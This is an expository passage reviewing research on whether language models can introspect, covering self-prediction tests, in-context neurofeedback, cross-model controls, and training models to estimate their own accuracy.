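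A model's prediction of its own answer is usually the same as its best guess at the correct one, so a clearer test would separate the two. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten, although both had predicted that the edit would not change their answers. Solving the problem correctly doesn't help with this prediction, because the model has to anticipate its own mistake.

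The researchers chose this example to illustrate failure, but across their benchmark, current models showed some ability to predict their own behavior. Zeng and colleagues avoid calling this introspection. A model could also make such predictions from cues in the prompt or from general knowledge of how language models behave, and the benchmark scores don't distinguish these sources from internal access.

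## Labels computed from the model's own activations

In the Delegate Game and the Second Chance Game, the question itself contains hints about what the model has to act on, such as how hard the question is or which answer looks right. An experimenter who can read a model's activations can instead label each piece of text by the activations it produced. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this by adapting neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For example, people try to lower a displayed score of their brain's fear response while looking at frightening pictures.

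For a language model, the score is a 0 or 1 that follows each sentence in the prompt. After many such examples, the model has to give the digit for a new sentence. Like K and R, these labels are arbitrary, but the prompt doesn't explain what they stand for.

### From a sentence to a digit

Li and colleagues took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour from a dataset called ETHICS. They used half of them to choose directions and the other half for the tests. At each layer of the network, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over all the tokens in a sentence to get a single list, h. They then chose a direction, w, and computed how far the sentence lies along it:

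a = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

A sentence gets the label 1 if its value of a is at or above the median, and 0 if it is below. In an invented example with lists of only two numbers, let w be (0.6, 0.8) and the median be 1.5. A sentence with h = (2, 1) has a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and gets a 1, while one with h = (1, 0.5) has a = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and gets a 0.

The researchers trained a probe to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour using the model's activations, and used the direction along which the probe separates the two as the moral direction. The other directions were principal components of the sentences' activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures less of the variation. The researchers tested components as late as the 512th. Most had little or no overlap with the moral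 direction and no obvious meaning.

The instructions described the digit as a score for the activation of the model's "brain" when it says the sentence, but didn't explain how to compute the score. The same request, "Say something", came before each sentence so that it wouldn't reveal the topic. The researchers then checked whether the model gave 0 or 1 the higher probability, so the model couldn't reason in writing before answering.

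This invented example shows what the model has to work with:

| Sentence | Digit |
|---|---|
| I returned the wallet I found to its owner. | 1 |
| I read my sister's diary while she was out. | 0 |
| I carried my neighbour's shopping upstairs. | 1 |
| I blamed a colleague for my own mistake. | 0 |
| I told the cashier she had given me too much change. | ? |

Most people would answer 1, although they know nothing about the activations of any language model.

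### Which directions the model could report

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest, and its accuracy levelled off higher there than on the principal components. It did better on early components than on late ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the model can report its activations along directions that have a clear meaning or capture much of the variation. In their view, these directions span a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than the full space of activations.

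They also trained a classifier with access to all of the model's activations. It predicted the labels much better than the model did, so the labels were not too noisy to predict. Li and colleagues take the gap to mean that the model can report only part of what its activations contain. But the model also had to work out from the examples which activation direction determined the digits, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of learning the rule.

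The average accuracy covers every layer, including the last, whose activations for the sentence the model cannot use when it chooses the digit. In a transformer, each layer can use what the previous layer computed for earlier tokens, but no layer comes after the last one. If a model predicts the last layer's labels correctly, it must be using something else, such as earlier layers.

Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those seen in standard in-context learning. They see its advantage as letting the experimenter specify exactly which internal state the model should report. However, the experimenter's choice of direction determines only what the digit measures, not how the model predicts it.

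### Shuffled labels and input-only classifiers

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two controls. In one, described earlier, they shuffled the human verdicts on the sentences before training the moral probe, so judging whether the behaviour was acceptable no longer helped the model predict the digits.

Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than if it had always given the more common digit. Llama 3.1 70B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had similar results.

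The other control tested whether a very simple observer could predict the labels from the text. A model begins by looking up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding of "bank" is the same in "river bank" and "bank loan". The average of a sentence's embeddings is in effect a summary of which words it contains, without their order.

Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these averages to predict the labels computed from the first principal component. With the same number of examples, the classifiers were at least as accurate as the language model. The results were similar for other components and for the 70-billion-parameter model.

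### Why meaningless labels did not prevent the false positive

Because the digits 0 and 1 are arbitrary responses, a model can't choose between them by copying a human description of its activations. But the model could still see the sentences, which determine the activations. A direction along which the activations vary a lot may therefore correspond to an obvious difference between the sentences. This difference is acceptability for the moral direction, and it might be something as superficial as length for a principal component.

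In the example above, returning a wallet is acceptable behaviour, so the sentence produces activations on one side of the median and gets a 1, as do the other acceptable sentences. After a few examples, the model can sort new sentences by acceptability and output the matching digit, just as it learns to label film reviews "foo" and "bar". It can therefore predict the labels without monitoring the activations that the experimenter used to compute them.

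Leaving the digits unexplained may even make this more likely, because the easiest pattern to find is often in the text. The same may be true of K and R labels learned from examples.

The input-only classifiers show that a model could match Llama's accuracy without access to its own activations, but they don't show how Llama did it. Cases where the text and the activations point to different labels would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the digit from the moral direction agrees with people's verdicts on 850 of 1,000 sentences. A model that only judges acceptability will get 85% of the digits right. A model that reads its activations should also get many of the other 150 right. Getting 110 of those 150 right would therefore be some evidence of access, but an overall accuracy of 85% would not. Even then, an experimenter would have to check whether particular words had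 caused the disagreements, since the model could have learned to respond to the same words.

### Labels for competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used labels that seem harder to guess from the text. They tested for one proposed indicator of consciousness in AI, the ability to form beliefs and update them through self-monitoring, though they do not claim that passing the test would prove consciousness. Their prompts make false claims that contradict something the model has learned. For example, one prompt cites Encyclopedia Britannica as saying that Fiat made the Infiniti QX and then asks who made it, although the model has learned that the answer is Nissan.

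The researchers let the model reason in writing and recorded its activations. They then copied these activations, one at a time, into a separate prompt in which the model was about to describe an unspecified "x". If the model then wrote about Fiat, they counted Fiat as present in that activation. The belief dominance of an answer is the share of recorded activations in which it is present:

belief dominance = activations that yield the answer / activations tested

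If 60 of 200 tested activations yielded "Fiat", its belief dominance would be 0.30. The researchers used the middle-to-upper layers and ignored positions in the text where neither answer ever appeared.

The researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and labelled these 1, 2 and 3. The model saw 30 questions with their labels, ten for each label, and then had to label at least 810 others. The prompt described the number only as a "brain" activation score. With three labels, the researchers took chance to be 0.33. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.42 and 0.48 and Llama 3.3 70B between 0.46 and 0.54. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma scored 0.39 to 0.43, while Llama scored 0.34 to 0.35, which was not significantly above chance.

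Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues considered the factual task difficult because there was no apparent surface pattern to learn. Singh and colleagues tested this with classifiers that received only the embeddings of two names from each question. One classifier received the subject and the suggested answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other received the true and suggested answers (Nissan and Fiat). Neither received the rest of the prompt, including whether the claim came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous post. The table gives the share of labels each classifier predicted correctly, for the true answer and for the suggested answer.

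| | Llama, true | Llama, suggested | Gemma, true | Gemma, suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test questions as they came** | | | | |
| Language model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Subject and suggested answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| True and suggested answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| **Equal numbers of each label** | | | | |
| Language model | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Subject and suggested answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
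| True and suggested answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the language models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on a cue as simple as how common a name is, since models recall facts about frequently mentioned things more reliably.

The best original result is also weaker in the lower half of the table. Llama's accuracy for the suggested answer falls from 0.54 to 0.39 when the test set has equal numbers of each label, so much of its apparent success came from the uneven mix of labels in the original test set.

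The classifiers learned from 450 questions and the language models from only 30, so the comparison is not quite even. The classifiers' results show that the two names contain enough information to predict the labels this well, but not that the pattern can be learned from 30 examples. But a large language model has already learned which names are famous, so it may need far fewer examples than a classifier trained from scratch.

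Timing is also a problem, because the label summarises activations that don't exist when the model does the labelling task. The researchers measured belief dominance while the model reasoned its way to an answer, typically over about 70 to 100 tokens on factual questions. In the labelling task, the model outputs a digit immediately, before any of that reasoning, so it has to predict the activations rather than read them. That might still require self-knowledge, as it would in the Second Chance Game, but it isn't direct monitoring of a current state.

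### Does injecting a belief show monitoring?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models were only matching patterns in the text. They therefore kept the question's text the same and changed the model's activations. They took an activation that encoded the suggested answer and added it to the activations for the tokens that followed that answer in the question. They reasoned that a model that relied only on patterns in the text would give the same labels as before.

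After the injection, Gemma rated the suggested answer to factual questions "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and "low" 20% of the time, down from 54%. Llama's "high" ratings for that answer rose from 7% to 24%. Both models also rated the true answer lower, with Llama's "low" ratings rising from 23% to 73%. The results on ambiguous pronouns were less consistent, with no effect in Llama.

Singh and colleagues reply that a model could show these changes without monitoring anything. Suppose Gemma has learned to output 3 when the suggested answer is a prominent name. It still has to represent the name in its activations to judge how prominent the name is. Adding more of "Fiat" to those activations could make the name seem more prominent and change the digit, even though the text is the same.

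The injection shows that the label depends on the activations, as does everything else a language model outputs. Singh and colleagues make the same point about sentiment analysis. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive or negative, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects.

Steinmetz Yalon and Mor Geva, the study's senior author, shared their data with Singh and colleagues and answered questions about their methods. Their help doesn't mean they accept the criticism. The original study had described its evidence for monitoring as preliminary.

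### Control as evidence of access

In human neurofeedback, people try to change the signal as well as recognise it. If a model could move its activations along a chosen direction while its text stayed the same, that would suggest it has some access to that direction. Li and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which they showed the model the labelled sentences and then told it to imitate either label 0 or label 1.

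In one version, the model wrote its own sentence, and its activations shifted as intended, most strongly along the moral direction. This is weak evidence of access, because a model can produce "moral" activations just by writing about kindness. Singh and colleagues note that the result is equally consistent with control over the text, which we already know models have.

In a stricter version, Li and colleagues supplied the sentence themselves, so the model couldn't choose its words. The effect was much smaller but did not disappear. They also swapped the labels 0 and 1 between the two groups of sentences to check that the model wasn't simply reacting to the digits.

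Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that results from even the stricter version could have an ordinary explanation. A model that has seen kind sentences labelled 1 and has to imitate 1 may start preparing a kind sentence of its own. That preparation could still affect its activations while it processes the supplied words.

Another of Li and colleagues' results suggests that the control was not very specific. Prompts aimed at one of the early components usually moved the activations along that component less than prompts aimed at other directions did. They estimated from how selectively the prompts worked that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions. Their criterion was that a prompt should affect its target more than it affected the average component, and a prompt could meet this criterion while also moving many other components.

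### A fixed sentence and a score

Aoki and colleagues wanted to prevent the model from working out the target from the text, so they told it to output the same sentence on every turn and to maximise a score. After each turn, the model received only the score, from 0 to 100. The score came from a probe that used the model's activations to estimate how positive the sentence was. On other datasets, the probe estimated how morally acceptable or how true the sentence was.

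Each session had 50 rounds of feedback. In one condition, a higher probe estimate earned a higher score. In another, the researchers reversed the scores, so that a probe estimate of 70% earned 30 points instead of 70. In a third, the scores were random. A model that can control the relevant activations should move them in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

Without the random condition, drift in the activations could have looked like successful control. On the sentiment dataset, for example, the middle-layer activations became more positive over time in all three conditions.

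The researchers ran 120 tests across four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets, five layers and two measures. One measure was the probe's estimate at the end of the session, and the other was the model's verdict on the sentence, for example "positive" or "negative". After correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, including 24 of the 60 tests on activations and 21 of the 60 on verdicts.

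The success rate varied by dataset and model. The sentiment dataset had 24 successes in 40 tests, and the true-or-false dataset had eight in 40. Qwen3 8B succeeded in 19 of 30 tests, while the larger Qwen3 32B succeeded in six of 30.

All the effects were small. For the activations, Aoki and colleagues measured them with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and every value was below 0.5. If d were 0.5 and the values followed bell curves, a random session that rewarded positive activations would have a higher value than a random session that rewarded negative ones only about 64% of the time. With no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

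Even these small effects may not come from the model's access to its own activations. A high score resembles approval, and 50 rounds of approval might make the model process a neutral sentence more positively even if it hasn't discovered the rule. Suppose the probe initially gives a sentence 0.6 for positivity. The model then sees a score of 60 in the condition that rewards positivity and 40 in the reversed one. If higher scores make its activations more positive, the activations in the two conditions will drift apart in the expected direction. If the probe starts at 0.4, they will drift apart in the opposite direction.

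In at least 13 of the 60 tests on activations, the activations moved against the reward (one-sided p > 0.97). An experimenter could check whether the scores themselves cause the shifts by replaying the scores from one session in another session with a different sentence, where they would have no connection to the model's current activations. If the activations shifted by the same amount, the original shift would not be evidence of control.

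Aoki and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model that a probe computed the score from its activations. This didn't help, with 38 of the 120 tests significant. The models' difficulty therefore probably didn't come from misunderstanding what kind of thing the score measured.

### Does failure count against access?

A model may fail on a random direction because it does not use that direction in its computation, so the shuffled-label result is weak evidence that the model lacks access to states such as confidence. Aoki and colleagues likewise say that failure in their task does not rule out the ability to control internal states.

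Neuroscience gives this defence some support. Li and colleagues cite evidence that subjects in neurofeedback experiments more readily learn to control a signal that fits their usual patterns of brain activity. People and animals have also learned to control single neurons, but this typically takes hours or days and involves lasting changes in the brain. The language models had only the examples in a prompt to learn from, and their weights did not change.

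A shortage of examples might also explain the failure. A model cannot identify one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions from a few hundred labelled sentences, because many directions fit the same labels. Singh and colleagues gave a Qwen model with a very long context enough examples to overcome this problem. It still did poorly on the shuffled labels, so a lack of examples is probably not the whole explanation, at least for that model.

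The shuffled labels also separate the two main accounts of the original result less well than they might seem to. If the model only classifies the text, it should fail when the labels are unrelated to the text's meaning. If it can read a few meaningful or high-variance directions, as Li and colleagues propose, it should also fail, because a probe trained on shuffled labels is likely to find a direction that is neither meaningful nor high-variance.

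But this defence shows only that limited access is possible. The models' success still isn't evidence of such access, because they succeeded on directions whose labels a simple observer could predict from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that some version of the method might still meet the requirement of privileged access.

Such a version would need a state that the model uses but that cannot be inferred from the text. Li and colleagues suggest applying their method to confidence judgments. Confidence is a good candidate because there is evidence that models use it when deciding whether to answer. An experimenter could label questions 0 or 1 according to the model's baseline entropy, and compare only questions on the same topic and of similar length. Before testing the model, the experimenter could train input-only classifiers and keep a set of questions on which these classifiers do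 no better than chance. If the model still predicted the digits for those questions, the result would be much harder to explain by surface cues. Failure would also be more informative than failure on a random direction, because the signal would be one that the model uses.

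## Whether an outside observer could report the same thing

A classifier that sees only word embeddings is a weak observer because it can't answer the questions itself. A second language model can answer them, and it was trained on much the same text as the first, so it can use almost every clue in a question that the first model could use without introspection. If the second model predicts the first one's behavior as well as the first predicts its own, then success at the task doesn't require introspection.

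An outside observer could report the same thing whatever symbols the models use, since a second model can output K and R too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's letters correctly predict its results on 75% of questions. If model B also predicts A's results correctly 75% of the time, A's letters are no more informative than B's. A may still have introspected, but the test gives no reason to think so. If B is right only 60% of the time, A may have private information, or B may just be worse at the task. Researchers can check the second possibility by also having A predict B's results.

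### Predicting the second character of an answer

Kadavath's team tried a version of this comparison in 2022, but most later work builds on *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Binder's team asked models about odd properties of answers the models had not given. For example, a model might have to name the second character it would output if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". In other questions, the model had to predict whether it would output an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without written reasoning.

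The researchers asked for a property of the model's response, such as its second letter, because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by ignoring those words and continuing the text. A model is also unlikely to have read what the second letter of its own response would be, so it can't easily copy the answer from its training text.

They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and then tested it on the same kinds of property in datasets it had not trained on. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behavior.

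| Model whose behavior is predicted | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Another model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage doesn't come from one of them being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

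Although each training example gave only the most likely answer, the trained models' probabilities also came to match how often they gave each answer. For instance, a model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should give "a" a probability of 70% as the second character. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3.

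In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without any questions about hypothetical answers. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions of its own behavior matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it had not simply memorized how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would first compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a model can't work out a whole story before it outputs its first token. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, the models did no better than if they had always given the most common answer.

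The advantage also disappeared on the more practical task of predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, did so 76.5% of the time. The training did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, and did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

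A model could simulate itself by completing the sentence, taking the second letter and outputting it, without representing the completion as its own. It might output the same letter if the question were about a typical assistant. An observer who could run Llama on the original prompt would also nearly always get the letter right, using about the same amount of computation. The result therefore shows privileged access only relative to an observer who has examples of Llama's behavior but can't run it.

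### Comparing a model with its near-twins

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in many other ways, and any model is more similar to itself than to another model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this similarity alone could make a model the best predictor of its own behavior. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no extra training. Some of these models differed from each other only in their random starting weights.

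The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in a small detail, which made one of them ungrammatical. They measured a model's preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ directly from the probabilities it gave them:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They averaged over both orders of the sentences so that a bias toward one digit would cancel out. If a model uses its own sentence probabilities to answer, its replies should match those probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's.

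Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's replies correlate at 0.40 with its own sentence probabilities and at 0.25 with those of an unrelated model. Although this difference looks like introspection, similarity between the models explains all of it if A's replies also correlate at 0.40 with the probabilities of a model nearly identical to A.

The results resembled this second case. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model or another model from the same family. The match differed significantly only for unrelated models. Song, Mahowald and Hu also found no evidence of introspection when they asked models which of two words better continued a text. The models understood the questions, since all of them judged grammar better than chance by both methods.

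A model may not need its own sentence probabilities to answer questions about grammar, because its training data also includes a lot of writing about grammar. This negative result may not extend to states such as confidence, then. It also doesn't contradict Binder's result, because Binder's models predicted themselves poorly before training too. Training nearly identical models to predict each other's second characters would show how much of the 13-to-17-point advantage comes from similarity.

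### Guessing the sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A temperature T changes each probability pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 become 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 at T = 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

Comşa and Shanahan used temperature as a case study in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). When they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it replied that it didn't have a specific one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. By their definition, a correct report counted as introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence and, through it, the report.

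In their reply on privileged access, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no specified style. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature was.

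The researchers then had models judge the temperature used to generate each other's sentences. The models' reports about themselves were no better than chance and no more accurate than another model's judgments.

Temperature is also hard for a model to introspect on. The setting takes effect only after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the model can infer it only from the resulting tokens. It could in principle detect that it had assigned these tokens low probability, which another model couldn't do as well, but these models showed no sign of doing so. Their failure is good evidence against trusting reports about temperature, but weaker evidence against trusting those about states that the network itself computes.

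### Reporting randomly chosen preferences

A second model can predict behavior that follows from common sense, so *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the randomly drawn preferences described earlier. These preferences were arbitrary, but the models reported them as ordinary numerical weights.

They invented 100 decision-makers and gave each a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always chose the flat with the higher total

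w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where x is the flat's normalised value on each attribute. If ceiling height had a weight of −80, a high ceiling would count heavily against a flat.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same 5,000 choices, 50 for each decision-maker, without giving them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine being Macbeth and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlations between the reported weights and those estimated from the models' choices.

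| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomly chosen preferences** | | |
| Reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports for other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| **New decision-makers, preferences not trained in** | | |
| Before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could not have reread their choices, because none appeared in the conversation. But they may have retrieved a description stored during training, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings."

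GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same choices, so it would be useful to compare one model's reports with the other's weights. If GPT-4o mini's reports matched GPT-4o's weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the shared training data would be enough to explain the accuracy of GPT-4o's reports. The control in the table, a model that had not trained on the choices, rules out common sense as an explanation but not the shared training data.

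The bottom rows address part of the objection, because the researchers hadn't trained the models to have any preferences for the new decision-makers. But the models' preferences for them weren't random, so another model might also guess what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Training on reports may also have taught the models how to use the −100 to 100 scale. Plunkett and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the models introspected.

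### Whether models know their own errors best

For questions of fact, the equivalent test is whether a model's confidence predicts its own errors better than it predicts another model's. Moran and Whiting call this individuated metacognition, which means judging one's own chances on a particular question without trying to answer it, using more than what models in general know. They asked 20 models for yes-or-no judgments on questions from six benchmarks.

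They then compared the models in pairs. If Claude indicates that it can answer a question and Gemini indicates that it can't, Claude should outperform Gemini on that question more often than the reverse. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on an easier mathematics set.

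Even these small values don't necessarily reflect self-knowledge. A weak model that always says "no" will look well informed next to a strong model that always says "yes". When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared everywhere except on the easier mathematics set. On that set, it was concentrated in pairs where only one model had reasoning training (median τ of 0.129), and the reasoning models had often solved the problem before giving their confidence.

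The average judgment of all the models predicted a model's errors better than that model's own judgments in nearly every case, even when the researchers asked the model 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one was 0.750 with the group's judgments and 0.622 with its own. But averaging over different models cancels out their individual biases, which asking one model repeatedly can't do. The group's average could therefore predict errors better even if each model had a little private information.

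*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found the same result in a different format. When untrained models judged whether answers were correct, they were not consistently better at judging their own answers than other models' answers.

A model's advantage over an outside observer in predicting its own correctness could be hard to see if models mostly fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict a model's correctness from that model's activations on the question, and others to predict it from other models' activations. Across all the questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

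But on about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so a signal that showed only whether Llama knew the answer would also predict well whether Qwen did. On the questions where only one model was right, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did on all three factual datasets, but still had no advantage on mathematics.

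The factual advantage was small. In a version of the analysis that included a larger Qwen model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 points on one trivia dataset, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would make sense if it reflected whether the model had retrieved a fact.

Choosing questions where the models disagree also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If Llama's activations indicate that Llama will answer correctly, they give the wrong prediction about Qwen on every question that Llama gets right and Qwen gets wrong. Some of the gap may come from this rather than from extra information in Qwen's activations. But Llama's activations could mislead this way only if they held information specific to Llama, so the result is still some evidence that models have private signals about what they can answer correctly.

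A probe finds information in the activations, while Moran and Whiting tested whether models could report it. Both results could be right if models have a weak private signal about facts but don't normally use it in their verbal judgments. In that case, training might teach them to use it.

### What models learn from training on their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct answer. A probe on the model's activations produced the prediction. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with that probability (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with it at 0.73 on held-out topics.

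The researchers then asked what the trained confidence actually followed. Besides accuracy, they measured output consistency, or how concentrated a model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy over the M answer options. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the second option is correct. Its accuracy is only 0.05, but its consistency is 0.69. A model that monitors only its certainty will wrongly predict that its answer is correct.

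On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed accuracy. For one Qwen model, it correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the same kind of training produced correlations of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model often gave high confidence on questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer.

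Yax and colleagues interpret accuracy tracking as third-person knowledge, like an observer's knowledge of someone's record, and consistency tracking as a first-person reading of the model's own state. The first interpretation fits the results well, since accuracy tracking didn't transfer to distant topics. The first-person interpretation needs a comparison with another model. Models tend to be uncertain about the same questions, so a probe on Llama's activations might also predict Qwen's consistency, even though it would have no access to Qwen's state.

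Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained the verbal response itself. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They then made many slightly altered copies of the model and moved its weights towards the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether it had answered correctly. Without the point for correct answers, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no".

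They measured success with a score that separates discrimination from a general tendency to say "yes":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" on questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" on questions it gets wrong. z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the replies carry no information about correctness.

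Qwen2.5 3B's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published rates imply that before training it said "yes" on about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, and that training raised these figures to 71% and 31%. Its trivia accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the training changed more than its self-assessment. But the score of the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 without this training.

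These gains can't come only from a habit of saying "yes" or "no" more often, because that would raise or lower both rates together. They could come from a better sense of which questions are hard. Park and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, but a sense of difficulty could carry over too. A model that has learned to say "no" to questions about minor officials in English can apply the same rule in Korean, or to questions about minor chemical compounds.

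Binder and colleagues regard transfer to very different questions as evidence of introspection, because links between a question's features and its difficulty should rarely hold on new topics. This argument is more convincing for narrow cues, such as a topic's name, than for obscurity, which makes questions harder in almost every field. Failure to transfer doesn't rule out introspection either, because a model might read its internal state correctly but not have learned how that state relates to accuracy in a new field.

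Wide transfer could also come from general knowledge about language models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behavior. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. Training on such cases improved the models' predictions on new kinds of prompt, including ones with a planted hint. The models may have learned how language models usually respond to edits, which an outside model could learn too. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected.

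Keeping the questions the same and changing what the model knows may be more informative. Park and colleagues partly did this by teaching models invented facts before the metacognitive training, which used only ordinary trivia. The models' self-assessments also improved for the invented facts, although the models had never practised judging whether they knew them.

An experimenter could combine this with a test of two nearly identical models. After training a model to output K for questions it would get right and R for the rest, one could make two copies and train each on a different, randomly chosen half of a list of invented facts. Each copy would then predict its own results and the other's on the whole list. Because the facts were assigned at random, a question's wording and apparent difficulty would not indicate which copy had been trained on the answer. If each copy's letters matched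 its own results much better than the other's, a shared sense of difficulty could not explain the difference. The letters might still reflect only how familiar a fact seemed, without any representation of knowing it.

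## Changing the model's internal state and watching the response

In tests that compare a model's choices across questions, differences in topic, wording or length could explain why the model passes on one question and answers another. An experimenter with access to the model's activations can rule out these explanations by running the same question twice, changing the activations in only one run, and checking whether the response changes.

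The usual method is activation steering, which changes the model's internal state by adding a chosen vector to the activations at one layer. Steering can show that a state affects a response, but it doesn't fully identify the state. For example, a vector meant to represent low confidence might also represent obscure topics. The model would then respond as if the question were about something obscure.

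### A fifth option

Dharshan Kumaran and four co-authors used steering in one phase of the four-phase experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In Phase 1, models answered 1,000 factual questions by outputting a number from 1 to 4. The wrong options ranged from plausible to absurd, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who had received an engineering award.

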